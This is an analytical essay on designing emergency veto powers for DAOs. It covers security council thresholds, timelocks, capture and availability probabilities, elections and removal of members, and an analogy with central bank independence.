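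The renewal then failed in the binding vote, as The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports. *[Draft] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council* (2026) called the ambiguity "dangerous in both directions" because a council with too little room might miss an attack, and one with too much could become a political veto. The new council took over in July 2026 with the same power to cancel, but it needs five of eight signatures instead of four. It can use this power only if at least one of the conditions listed in *Introducing the Newest ENS Security Council* (ENS, 2026) applies.

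| Condition | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Constitutional breach | The proposal violates a specific article |
| Stolen authority | Treasury assets would go to someone who gained the right to them through fraud, stolen credentials or a flaw in the proposal system |
| Corrupt vote on core contracts | Bribery, vote buying or a flash loan secured the vote, and the council publishes documents to prove it |
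| Improper majority | The proposal would have lost without votes gained through, for example, fraud, a flash loan or undisclosed coordinated buying |
| Unaccountable transfer | A significant part of the treasury would go to an account that doesn't answer to the DAO, except as reasonable pay for authorised services |

In the third attempt to fund goldCOMP at Compound, a council applying the 2024 grounds would have had to decide whether the Golden Boys were malicious, which Humpy denied. Under the rule on improper majorities, it would have needed to show only that undisclosed, coordinated buying supplied the winning margin. In its May warning, OpenZeppelin had already traced many of the group's votes to a common source, so a council could have made that case before any funds moved.

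The new conditions don't cover honest mistakes. Compound's guardian could cancel an upgrade with a bug like the one in Proposal 62, but ENS's council would have no grounds to. ENS could fix much of this problem with little political risk by letting its council cancel a proposal when the proposer agrees it contains an error.

### Scope and authority

Powers broader than a veto vary much more in how many people they affect. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts them in a grid by scope and authority. Scope has five levels: a whole network, one asset wherever people hold it, one protocol (an application such as a lending service), one module of a protocol, or particular accounts. Authority is who can trigger the action, which may be a fixed set of key holders, a council with a limited mandate, or a vote. The following cases come from five of the grid's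 15 cells.

| Scope | Authority | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Key holders | BNB Chain, October 2022: the operators who produce its blocks halted the whole blockchain during a $570 million theft |
| Asset | Council | Gnosis, November 2025: a board stopped several major tokens from leaving through the bridge to other blockchains |
| Protocol | Council | Radiant Capital, October 2024: a council paused the service on three blockchains within two hours of the start of a $50 million theft |
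| Module | Vote | MakerDAO, March 2023: voters changed the settings of one exchange facility after the stablecoin USDC fell below a dollar |
| Account | Key holders | Sonic, November 2025: its developer froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours |

A narrow action spares people who have nothing to do with the problem. BNB Chain's halt stopped every application on the network, while Sonic's freeze affected only the suspect. But it is easier to get around a narrow action. Sonic blocked transfers sent from the frozen addresses, but the thief signed permissions that let another address collect the tokens, and 78.5% of the money was lost.

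The source of the authority can matter as much as the scope. The exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden freezing capabilities. VeChain objected that its block list came from a 2019 community vote after a theft, and that no administrator could add to it alone. In Elem and Talmon's terms, the two sides agreed on the scope but disagreed about the authority.

The grid doesn't distinguish between kinds of action, such as freezing tokens and seizing them. After a theft in November 2025, a seven-member multisig at StakeWise destroyed the stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issued new ones to an address the DAO controlled, recovering $20.7 million. This has the same scope in the grid as Sonic's freeze, because both targeted particular accounts. But a group that can destroy and reissue tokens in any account can take anyone's money, which the power to freeze accounts doesn't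 allow. A designer should therefore list permitted and forbidden acts separately from scope. Curve, a crypto exchange, lists both for its emergency council, which can stop new token rewards but can't block deposits or withdrawals.

Different groups can also hold different powers. Liqwid, a lending service, gave its core team a switch that lets one person halt transaction processing within 5 to 15 minutes if its price data fails. A separate multisig can pause the markets with four signatures. The multisig is slower, but it is available for problems that need more than one person's judgement.

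### The expected cost of each arrangement

Elem and Talmon also give a formula for choosing between arrangements:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σₕ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

Here m is the arrangement, such as a council that can pause the system, and h is a type of incident.

- CentralizationCost(m) is the standing cost, which the DAO bears even if nobody ever uses the power. For instance, its token may be worth less because people trust the system less. It is hard to measure.
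- Pr[h] is the probability of the incident in the period under consideration.
- Time(m) is how long the arrangement takes to contain an incident.
- DamageRate(h) is the loss for each hour that the incident continues.
- BlastRate(m) is the disruption that the response causes to everyone else. Despite its name, the formula treats it as a one-off cost.

The sum adds up the expected losses from every type of incident.

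A hypothetical DAO has $100 million at risk and a 5% chance of an attack that drains $20 million an hour. Any response causes $2 million of disruption. Key holders could contain the attack in 30 minutes, a council in 75 minutes, and a vote in several days.

| In $ million | Key holders | Council | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen before containment | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Disruption | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total if attacked | 12 | 27 | 102 |
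| 5% of that total | 0.60 | 1.35 | 5.10 |
| Standing cost | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expected cost | 2.10 | 2.15 | 5.30 |

The example caps the loss at $100 million because a thief can't take more than the DAO has. The published formula has no cap, so for a three-day vote it would give a loss of $1.44 billion and an expected cost of $72.3 million.

The $50,000 difference between the key holders and the council is too small to settle the choice between them. The council would be cheaper if the key holders' standing cost were $1.6 million instead of $1.5 million, or if the chance of an attack were 4% instead of 5%. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, and Elem and Talmon describe the standing cost and the disruption as aids to thinking rather than quantities a designer can measure with confidence.

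The vote's last place is more certain. It does worse than having no emergency power at all, which would cost 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. The money is gone by the time the vote ends, so the DAO has paid for the power and the disruption without saving anything. A vote might still recover stolen money later, but the formula doesn't count that.

The formula also leaves out the harm from using the power by mistake, which is the main worry about a veto. And it is doubtful that a pause does the same harm however long it lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause isn't three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. That may be true of a few hours, but borrowers who can't repay their loans for a week are much worse off than those who wait an hour.

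The calculation is different for a veto over proposals, because a malicious proposal takes no money until it executes, and then takes the full amount at once. If the invented DAO faced a malicious proposal with a two-day timelock, either the key holders or the council would cancel it in time, so the key holders' extra speed would not reduce losses. With the same disruption cost, the expected totals would be $1.6 million for the key holders and $0.9 million for the council. A designer with a timelock can therefore choose the arrangement with the lowest standing cost, as long as it can reliably act before the delay runs out.

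### What past interventions show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of them, which involved $9.6 billion in losses. The rest were mostly economic collapses and scams that no pause could have stopped. Someone intervened in 130 of the 601, and Elem and Talmon verified the details of 52 interventions. Most were responses to thefts through faulty code or stolen keys rather than to malicious proposals, so they are only indirect evidence about vetoes.

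| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | Days or weeks | 87.8% |

These times exclude any delay in detecting a problem, because they are measured from the first credible alert or later. When thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, nobody detected the theft for six days.

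The success rates don't show that voting contains attacks best. The figure for votes is the average of five scores (100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%), and in at least two of those cases somebody else had already stopped the money from moving. In May 2025, thieves stole $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the network and confirm its transactions, froze $162 million by refusing to process anything from two of the thieves' addresses. A vote later authorised recovering that money, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. The case's score of 73% is about the share of the stolen money that the validators had frozen before the vote. At Gnosis, a freeze also came first, and the community then took about 30 days to change the blockchain's rules and recover $9.4 million. MakerDAO's vote dealt with a falling stablecoin rather than a theft.

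The sample also favours votes because people hold a vote only when there is still something to save. Euler, a lending service with no administrator who could intervene immediately, lost $197 million in March 2023 and recovered the money through negotiation. Elem and Talmon reasonably leave Euler out of the voting group, since no vote contained the attack, but the case shows what can happen to a system that has only a vote to rely on. Counting Euler as a sixth case with a score of zero would lower the voting group's average to 73%.

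Elem and Talmon accept that the figure for votes reflects recovery more than containment. They are more confident about councils, which they call the "sweet spot" between speed and trust. Nine cases are weak support for that claim, especially since the councils and the key holders faced different attacks. *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum summary of the same research, reports that the overall success rate rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025 and attributes the rise to growing professionalism. A rate that changes this much in one year probably depends heavily on which attacks happened, so the 16-percentage-point gap between councils and key holders doesn't mean much.

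Narrow actions, against accounts or modules, did at least as well as broad actions against whole protocols or networks. Their average success rate was 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for broad actions. The medians were only 25.8% and 10.0%, because a few interventions saved nearly everything while many saved little. The study didn't measure how much harm either type did to bystanders. The low medians are a reason to stop a bad decision before it executes, when all of the money is still there.

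### How long the timelock must be

A veto holder has to notice a bad proposal, judge whether the grounds for a veto apply, and collect the signatures. The timelock D must cover all three:

D ≥ t(notice) + t(judge) + t(sign).

There is little evidence on any of these times. The attack on BonkDAO, on Solana, gives a rough idea of how long noticing can take. In July 2026 an attacker took about $20 million from its treasury after buying about $4.1 million of its BONK token, just enough to pass the 1% approval threshold. Hypernative (2026), a security company, notes that BonkDAO had no timelock. According to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, the DAO acknowledged the theft just over eight hours after voting closed, and by then outsiders had already mapped the attack. Its team may have known earlier. But the proposal had been public since June 30, and nobody stopped it during the vote.

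Veto holders who read the code can judge what a proposal does while voting is still open, but they can't judge where the votes came from until people cast them. Most of the votes for the third goldCOMP proposal came just before voting closed, so a council would have had to investigate them during the timelock.

Target response times vary widely. *Emergency Pause Runbook*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, sets a target of less than two hours for an emergency response. *Emergency Procedures*, guidance from the same framework, recommends signers in different time zones and backups for those who can't be reached. Threshold DAO's *Urgent Response and Multisig Signing Procedures* plans for its nine-member committee to take urgent action within 12, 24 or 48 hours, but the limit has not yet been chosen. Responding to a real emergency on a holiday could take longer than these targets.

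Suppose it takes eight hours to notice a proposal and twelve to judge it. A group that signs within two hours needs 22 hours in total, which fits easily within ENS's two-day timelock and barely within a one-day timelock. A group that takes 48 hours to sign needs 68, so it couldn't veto a proposal in time under a two-day timelock. Shortening the signing time is usually better than lengthening the timelock, because a longer timelock also delays every legitimate proposal.

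Where the DAO puts the delay also matters. Compound's review period comes before it records each account's votes, so members who spot an attack can gather more votes against it. ENS recorded voting power almost immediately, so members who saw a hostile proposal could oppose it only with the votes they already had. A participant in AvsA's thread pointed out that an attacker could buy tokens, submit a proposal, vote seconds later and sell the tokens at once. A timelock helps the veto holders rather than the voters, so a DAO that has a timelock but no delay before voting depends more on its council.

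Even when a proposal is an urgent repair, a DAO is safer keeping the full timelock that applies to every other proposal and letting a council switch off the faulty part in the meantime, as ENS now does. If repairs had a shorter timelock than treasury transfers, an attacker could disguise a theft as a repair, because repairs change code.

### What happens after a veto

In the simplest arrangement, cancelling a proposal leaves everything as it was. This works only if the cancellation is final. In the ENS thread, a developer of voting contracts warned that ENS's council would cancel proposals in the timelock without updating the voting contract. The voting contract might then list a cancelled proposal as having succeeded, which would let anyone queue it again and force the council to cancel it repeatedly. Another participant tested this and found that the voting contract would still list the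 proposal as queued, so nobody could queue it again. Versions of this code differ, so other DAOs need to run the same test on their own contracts.

Keeping things as they were isn't always safe. If the council cancels a repair because its code contains an error, the original fault remains. For honest mistakes, it makes more sense to send the proposal back with reasons so that its sponsor can correct it, but the corrected version needs another vote, which takes a week or more at both Compound and ENS. In the meantime, the DAO may need someone who can pause the faulty part.

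A DAO could also hold a second vote to confirm or reject the vetoed decision. Whether that helps depends on what went wrong the first time. If an attacker won by surprise, a second vote gives everyone else time to respond. At Compound, a second vote would have overturned the July result if opponents had turned out as they did in May. If the attacker won with a flash loan, they no longer have the borrowed votes, but they could borrow again unless the DAO has changed its rules. An attacker who owns enough tokens to win once can probably win again.

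Voting power is also very concentrated in ordinary times. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) found that the largest delegate held a median of 42% of delegated votes across 52 DAOs. In about two-thirds of the DAOs where they could compare the figures, that delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum, though not necessarily to win. A second vote would therefore often put the same question to the same few people.

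At ENS, voters can't overrule a veto by passing the proposal again, because the council could cancel it again. The council could even cancel a proposal to take away its own power, as AvsA acknowledged before the council existed. A DAO could instead let a large enough majority override a veto in a second vote. That would protect the DAO from an obstinate council, but an attacker would also know how many votes to buy.

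A futarchy must also decide what happens to the trades when a proposal is cancelled. If a cancelled proposal counts as failed, the market reverses the trades in the "pass" branch. Traders then lose nothing on a bad proposal that the veto holders catch, so the "pass" price reflects only the outcomes they expect if the proposal takes effect. For example, a proposal might be equally likely to be honest, making the token worth $1.04, or malicious, making it worth $0.94, while the token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails. Without a veto, the "pass" price would be $0.99 and the proposal would fail. If traders expect the veto holders to catch four out of five malicious versions, the "pass" price rises to about $1.023, enough to clear a 2% margin. That price is right as long as the veto works as well as traders expect. If the veto holders actually catch only one in five, the token is worth slightly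 less than $1.00 on average when such a proposal takes effect, and the DAO would have done better to reject it.

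## Choosing the veto holders and the number of signatures

The number of signatures required partly determines whether veto holders catch four in five malicious proposals or only one in five. Too few honest signers may respond before the timelock ends, so a bad proposal takes effect. An attacker may also gain control of enough signers, through theft, bribery or threats, to use the veto themselves. Requiring more signatures makes such a takeover less likely but makes it more likely that honest signers will fail to block a bad proposal in time.

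### How the threshold changes both risks

Suppose an attacker gains control of each signer with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of controlling at least m of the n signers is

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i signers out of n. If each signer responds in time with probability q, the chance that at least m respond has the same form:

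P(act) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n.

The crypto exchange Drift had a 2-of-5 council, meaning any two of its five members could act, when thieves robbed it. Arbitrum, a rollup (a network that processes transactions itself and records the results on Ethereum), uses a 9-of-12 council. If each member independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has about a 2.3% chance of capturing the 2-of-5 council and about a 4 in 10 billion chance of capturing the 9-of-12 council. But if each member independently has an 80% chance of being available when needed, the smaller council can act in time 99.3% of the time and the larger one only 79.5%.

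| Council | Chance of capture | Chance of acting in time | Refusals that block action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 1 in 44 | 99.3% | 4 |
| 4-of-8 | 1 in 2,700 | 99.0% | 5 |
| 5-of-8 | 1 in 65,000 | 94.4% | 4 |
| 6-of-8 | 1 in 2.5 million | 79.7% | 3 |
| 9-of-12 | 1 in 2.7 billion | 79.5% | 4 |

The last column, n − m + 1, is the number of refusals needed to block an action. Blocking takes four refusals in both the 2-of-5 and the 9-of-12 council, which is all but one of the signers in the smaller council but only a third of those in the larger. With p at 5%, an attacker is about 75 times as likely to control four or more signers in the larger council (0.22% against 0.003%).

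Adding signers can be better than just raising the threshold. A 4-of-8 council is almost as likely to act as a 2-of-5 council and about 60 times less likely to be captured, although the DAO has to find three more suitable people. On these assumptions, ENS's move from 4-of-8 to 5-of-8 made capture about 24 times less likely but raised the chance of failing to act from 1.0% to 5.6%.

The value of q depends on how long the signers have to respond. If each signer has a 95% chance of responding within the timelock, a 9-of-12 council can act 99.8% of the time, so a longer timelock makes a high threshold more practical. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), a comparison by an organisation that rates rollups, reports that Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours to act on average. That may be quick enough to veto a proposal in a two-day timelock, but it is too slow to stop a theft in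 progress.

### When signers fail together

These odds assume that signers fail independently, which is rarely true. Buterin uses the same formula in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) and warns about "common mode failures", such as signers colluding or all being hacked in the same way.

Suppose there is also a probability c that one event compromises every signer at once. The chance of capture becomes

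c + (1 − c) × P(capture).

If c is 1%, the risk for the 2-of-5 council rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. For the 9-of-12 council it rises from 4 in 10 billion to 1%, and adding more signers can't bring it below 1%. Looking for shared weaknesses is therefore much more useful for a large council than adding a thirteenth member.

Software is one such weakness. According to OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, the theft from the exchange Bybit is thought to have started on the computer of a developer at Safe, which makes multisig software. Arbitrum's council also uses a Safe multisig. Signers who check transactions through the same website can all see the same false description, even if each keeps their key secure.

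Signers can also rely on the same source of information. At Scroll, another rollup, the development team wrote the instructions that council members used to check upgrades. L2BEAT thinks this led more members to check, and they often found mistakes in the instructions. But a dishonest team could have misled anyone who followed the instructions without examining the code.

When signers share an employer, this adds more to the risk that corrupt signers can block the council than to the risk that they can act on its behalf. Suppose three of the 12 signers work for one company, and an attacker who takes over the company (again with a probability of 5%) controls all three. The chance of capturing nine signatures rises to only about 1 in 17 million. The chance that corrupt signers can block the council rises from 0.2% to 1.9%, because an attacker who controls the company needs only one more signer.

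OpenZeppelin nevertheless recommends letting organisations hold seats, with up to three keys per seat, any one of which can sign for the organisation. If the keys were independent, the chance of reaching a seat in time would rise from 80% to 99.2%, but the chance of the seat being compromised would also rise, from 5% to 14.3%. With 12 such seats, a 9-of-12 council could almost always act, and the chance of capture would still be about 1 in 280,000. Colleagues' keys aren't independent, so the real improvement would be smaller, but the idea is sound for a council that needs many signatures quickly. OpenZeppelin discloses that it sits on Arbitrum's council, so it has an interest in how these rules treat organisations.

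### Why a veto needs fewer signatures than an upgrade

The right threshold depends on what a thief could do with the keys. For example, a DAO might have a $100 million treasury, eight signers and a 5% chance of a malicious proposal that would take everything. Capture of the council might cost $5 million in ransom and blocked work if it can only cancel proposals, but the full $100 million if it can change code. With p at 5% and q at 80%, the expected losses are as follows.

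| Signatures needed | From failing to act | Total for a cancel-only council | Total for a council that can change code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | $6,000 | $35,000 | $585,000 |
| 4 of 8 | $52,000 | $54,000 | $89,000 |
| 5 of 8 | $281,000 | $281,000 | $283,000 |

In the table, expected loss is lowest when the veto requires three signatures and code changes require four. Both thresholds rise if signers are easier to reach, and all the inputs are invented, so a real DAO can't use the table to choose its own numbers. The veto needs fewer signatures because capturing it does less harm, and in general, as the harm from capture falls, failing to act becomes the more important error.

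When a council has to step in to prevent harm, a high threshold can even help the attacker, who needs to bribe fewer members to block it. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives the example of Optimism's main network, where the Optimism Foundation could make itself the only party able to propose or challenge withdrawals. The council could reverse a fraudulent withdrawal, but only if 10 of its 13 members signed within seven days. The foundation could therefore have stolen the money by bribing four members to do nothing, or just one if the rule had required all 13 signatures.

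The same problem affects Arbitrum's veto, which needs nine signatures. L2BEAT counts this high threshold as a strength because the company that runs the network can't easily get the council to block a proposal the community wants. But someone who has bought a vote can also prevent a veto by getting just four council members to stay silent, and nobody can tell a bribed member from one who was away. This is a serious weakness for a DAO whose main worry is purchased votes.

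OpenZeppelin also warns that attackers could submit so many proposals at once that a council that can only veto couldn't analyse them and cancel all the dangerous ones in time. A lower threshold helps here too, because each cancellation is easier to arrange.

Some organisations require more signatures for some powers than for others. Scroll required nine of 12 signatures for an upgrade but let three of the same 12 members pause the network. An OpenZeppelin guide co-written by Lewellen suggests a simple majority for pausing and a higher threshold for upgrades. Buterin would let any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two, which gives the others time to gather six of eight signatures. A DAO could adapt this by letting one signer extend the timelock and requiring four or five to cancel the proposal. It would need to limit how often each signer could extend the timelock, or one malicious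 signer could hold up every proposal.

Giving the same people the power to make changes and the power to veto them can remove a safeguard. Arbitrum's 12 council members once controlled two multisigs. One needed nine signatures to change the code immediately, and the other needed seven to change it after a delay of about 13 days. The first was meant to stop malicious changes by the second. L2BEAT pointed out in its *Constitutional AIP* that if seven members backed such a change, the other five would be too few to block it, so the real threshold was seven. Arbitrum raised the lower threshold to nine.

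That fixed the mismatch, but the same 12 people still hold both powers. A separate group with its own keys could cancel a malicious upgrade even after thieves had taken control of the first group. This works only if the first group can't bypass the delay or replace the second group's members.

### L2BEAT's requirements

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* is the best-known standard for a council's composition. It sorts rollups into three stages, from Stage 0, which a few people control, to Stage 2, which code controls. For Stage 1, the middle stage, it requires a security council with at least eight participants and a threshold of at least 75%. The participants must be "decentralized and diverse enough", possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and the project must publish their names or pseudonyms.

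According to Buterin, Stage 1 also requires that enough members to block the council come from outside the main organisation. *Security Council*, a page from Base, the rollup started by the exchange Coinbase, describes the same requirement. The current specification has no such rule, but it counts all of an organisation's keys as one participant, which has much the same effect. In a council of eight separate participants, the operator can be only one of them, so at least seven are outsiders, and any three of those can block a 6-of-8 vote.

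L2BEAT calculates the threshold as the smallest number of organisations that could supply enough signatures. If three members of a 9-of-12 council worked for one company, that company and six other members could supply the nine signatures. L2BEAT would count the council as 7-of-10, which is only 70%. Arbitrum's constitution allows up to three members from one organisation, so an election that followed its rules could still lose Arbitrum its Stage 1 rating.

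Veto holders from separate organisations may still depend on the operator. In February 2026, changes to Base needed approval from nine of 12 signers: the 11 members of its council and Coinbase, which runs Base. Four of the six organisations with council seats ran products on Base and may be reluctant to oppose Coinbase. Four refusals were enough to block an upgrade, so a court order to the five council members in the United States could have stopped one.

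The 75% rule applies to councils that can change a rollup's code, so a DAO shouldn't copy it for a veto that can only cancel proposals. ENS's 5-of-8 council has only that power, so falling short of 75% isn't a defect. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), a longer explanation of the standard, says that the stages measure decentralisation, not security from bugs.

### Elections and appointments

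Arbitrum elects its council. Under Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, the 12 members form two cohorts of six, and each election replaces one cohort. An election takes 49 days:

1. Candidates have a week to come forward. Members of the other cohort can't stand.
2. In the second week, if there are more than six candidates, each needs support from 0.1% of all votable tokens.
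3. The Arbitrum Foundation spends two weeks checking the candidates and removes any who fail.
4. Token holders vote for three weeks. Votes count in full for the first week, and then their weight falls steadily to zero.

Arbitrum's election rules reduce the weight of late votes, which makes last-minute surprise voting nearly useless. At Compound, most of the votes for the third goldCOMP proposal came in the last 34 minutes. Under Arbitrum's rules, votes cast that late would have less than 0.2% of their normal weight.

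Members of Arbitrum DAO's Security Council used to serve for one year, with an election every six months. Voters moved to two-year terms in August 2026 (Arbitrum DAO, *Security Council*). The proposal, *Ratification of Security Council Election Process Improvements* (2026), argued that frequent elections were tiring voters and candidates. It dropped an earlier plan to let sitting members skip the nomination stage, because many delegates thought that incumbents should have to win fresh support.

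Electing a council is awkward because the token holders choose the people who may have to overrule a token vote. Arbitrum lets voters divide their tokens among candidates, with each token counting for one candidate. Someone with more than two-sevenths of the votes (about 29%) can guarantee two of the six seats in each election, because their opponents don't have enough votes to put five other candidates ahead. After two elections they would have four allies on the council, enough to block any veto. In at least half of the DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, one delegate held more than two-sevenths of the delegated votes. At Arbitrum, winning four seats would take more than a year, and the foundation's checks might catch the candidates, so an established large holder is a greater danger than someone who borrows tokens for a week.

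Election results also have to take effect, and at Arbitrum, contracts install the winners. Monica and Iglesias (2025), in *Offchain Labs Security Council Update*, found that a candidate listed twice could have prevented a cohort from being replaced, a bug the developers fixed. At Optimism, the outgoing council has to sign to admit its successors, so members who had lost an election could refuse to leave.

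In *Confirming the ENS DAO Security Council Members*, alextnetto.eth named eight people for ENS's first council, and voters could only accept or reject the whole list. Five were delegates already attached to the contract that voted against proposals. The other three were chosen for their delegated votes, past activity, financial stake in ENS and spread of jurisdictions. All eight agreed to abstain from the vote, although their abstentions still counted towards the quorum. For the next council, katherine.eth proposed instead to elect eight members, who would sign a binding agreement with the ENS Foundation.

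L2BEAT compared five rollup councils and concluded that election, rotation, public identities and technical skill make a council hard to capture. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. Scroll's council is a good argument for appointment, because Scroll chose the members itself and L2BEAT found them highly technical and independent. But Scroll's team later dissolved the council without a DAO vote. Appointment can produce capable veto holders, but they need protection against removal by the people who appointed them.

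### Names and pseudonyms

Publishing signers' names lets voters check whether two of them share an employer, and gives the DAO someone to hold responsible. An agreement like ENS's is also hard to enforce against a person nobody can identify. Pseudonyms make the threshold less reliable too, because one person might hold several seats. If one person secretly held three of Arbitrum's 12 seats, the council would be as easy to block as if three members worked for the same company.

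Pseudonyms make it harder for criminals to find and threaten council members. OpenZeppelin lists physical coercion among the dangers to Arbitrum's council, which protected more than $14 billion at the time. It calculates that an attack would be worthwhile even at $1 billion per member, since nine signatures would cost $9 billion. Members of a cancel-only council can't hand over the treasury, so they face much less risk and have less reason to hide their names.

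OpenZeppelin would allow at most three pseudonymous members on Arbitrum's council. It gives no reason for choosing three, but three members can't block a 9-of-12 vote. It also warns that identity checks have limits, since a person with a genuine passport may still be acting for someone else.

Some councils compromise between naming their signers and keeping them anonymous. Arbitrum's foundation verifies members' identities, though members can be pseudonymous to the public. Base names the organisations on its council and the countries where their signers live, but not the individual signers. These arrangements keep some legal recourse and make signers harder to target, but outsiders have to trust whoever checked the identities. For a cancel-only veto, public names seem the better default, with exceptions for people who face a specific threat.

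### Pay, conflicts and removal

Arbitrum has paid its council members $5,000 a month in its own token, according to *Security Council Members*, a guide for voters from around the time of the March 2024 election. At that rate, 12 members cost $720,000 a year. A salary can't compete with a billion-dollar bribe, but it can pay for members to be available, and the guide asks for people willing to get up for a drill at 3 a.m. *Security Council*, from another DAO, Everclear, describes the pay as compensation for both the work and the risk.

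Everclear also makes candidates disclose possible conflicts of interest before they campaign, and allows at most two members from the same organisation, down from three. Under Arbitrum's constitution, voters shouldn't elect anyone whose conflicts would prevent them from acting in Arbitrum's interests, such as someone tied to a direct competitor.

Members also have an interest in their own powers and terms. At Arbitrum, one council member with delegated votes abstained on the proposal for longer terms, and another publicly supported it. At ENS, avsa.eth sat on the first council and wrote the proposal to renew it, which was rejected. Sitting members know better than most people what a council needs, so it makes sense to let them write such proposals but ask them to abstain from voting, as ENS did when it confirmed its first council.

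Removal is difficult to design because an attacker would also like to remove the veto holders. Arbitrum removes a council member only if nine members agree, or if five-sixths of the votes cast favour removal and votes in favour and abstentions together make up at least 10% of all votable tokens. The five-sixths threshold stops a bare majority from voting out the members before it submits a malicious proposal. But it also lets anyone with slightly more than a sixth of the votes protect a corrupt member from the voters, and four corrupt members can block their colleagues from removing any of them. Voters would then have to pass a constitutional change to reduce the council's powers or abolish it. This needs only a majority, with a quorum of half the delegated tokens, up to a maximum of 450 million. An attacker with a majority could also pass such a change, but nine council members could veto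 it.

Members who disappear are a more ordinary problem. If two of the 12 lose their keys and the threshold stays at nine, the council's chance of acting falls from 79.5% to 37.6%. Base requires its members to sign a test message regularly to show they still control their keys. Lewellen's guide describes a program at Optimism that allows inactive members to be removed while keeping the threshold at 75% or more. A DAO can safely make it much easier to remove members for inactivity than for misconduct, because a missed test is a matter of fact and active members can avoid removal by signing.

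## Weighing the veto against trust in the mechanism

Even when a DAO chooses its veto holders well, their power gives voters and traders a reason to doubt that a result will stand. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, asking how strictly a government should commit to an inflation policy when it may later have good reason to depart from it.

### A government that can override its central bank

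A government that promises low inflation has an incentive to break the promise. If workers believe the promise, they accept modest wage rises. The government can then create unexpected inflation, which makes labour cheaper and reduces unemployment. But workers expect this and ask for larger rises, so the country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs.

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, give a simple version in which average inflation is

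χθũ / (1 + ε),

and the banker responds to a shock that adds µ to unemployment by raising inflation by

χθµ / (1 + ε + χθ²).

Here ũ is the unemployment rate when inflation holds no surprises, χ is how much society cares about unemployment relative to inflation, θ is how strongly surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and ε is the banker's extra dislike of inflation. If χ and θ are 1 and ũ is 5%, a banker who shares society's views (ε = 0) produces average inflation of 5% and offsets half of each shock. A strict banker with ε = 4 gets average inflation down to 1% but offsets only a sixth of each shock, which leaves more people out of work in a slump.

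In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, the government appoints a strict central banker but can dismiss the banker at a cost, c. It does so only if taking over is worth more than c. The banker knows this and gives way after an extreme shock to avoid dismissal.

In the same example, with expected inflation held at 1% for simplicity, overriding the strict banker is worth 4 of the model's welfare units to the government in an ordinary year and 16 in a year when a shock adds six points to unemployment. If c is 9, the government leaves the banker alone in the ordinary year. In the bad year, the banker raises inflation to 3% instead of the 2% they would have preferred, which is just enough that overriding would gain the government no more than c.

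If c were zero, the government would take over every year and inflation would return to 5%. If c were 100, the banker could ignore any slump that added less than 24 points to unemployment. The best value lies somewhere in between, but the theory is less useful for finding it than for ruling out the extremes. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts calculate that a more volatile economy should give its central bank less independence. When they tested this and three other predictions on 19 industrial countries, the result for volatility was not statistically significant, and only one of the other three was.

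### Making a veto costly to misuse

In a DAO, the vote or market corresponds to the strict banker, and the council to the government. Suppose the council's members would together gain $100,000 by blocking a reform they dislike, and would lose $2 million if an attacker emptied the treasury. They block both the reform and the attack if using the veto costs them nothing, only the attack if it costs between $100,000 and $2 million, and neither if it costs $5 million.

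A high signature threshold makes vetoes harder to arrange, and it hinders good vetoes as much as bad ones.

Published reasons are more useful because they make the penalty for a veto depend on the circumstances. Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that a commitment holds when some audience can see a breach and punish it, and that audiences differ in what they can excuse. Voters notice when a government fires a central banker, but they can distinguish only a few kinds of circumstances. Specialists who follow monetary policy can tell a justified departure from an unjustified one.

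Most token holders resemble the voters in this account. They rarely take part, and might learn only that a council overruled a vote. Delegates and active traders could check whether the council had good grounds, but only if it states them and publishes its evidence, as ENS now requires when its council alleges a corrupt vote. The council would then lose much more trust over an unjustified veto than over a justified one.

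A DAO could also make veto holders post a bond, which they forfeit if a veto proves unjustified. If token holders judge whether a veto was justified, an attacker who has just bought a majority can punish the council for stopping the attack. An outside arbitrator avoids this problem, but a large bond can still discourage justified vetoes. A council member who earns $5,000 a month has little reason to risk a $100,000 bond to protect other people's money.

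Lohmann's banker gives way before the government has to act, and proposers who expect a veto may likewise rewrite a proposal or never submit it. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor measure of a council's influence. A council that has never cancelled anything may still have deterred thefts or discouraged reforms.

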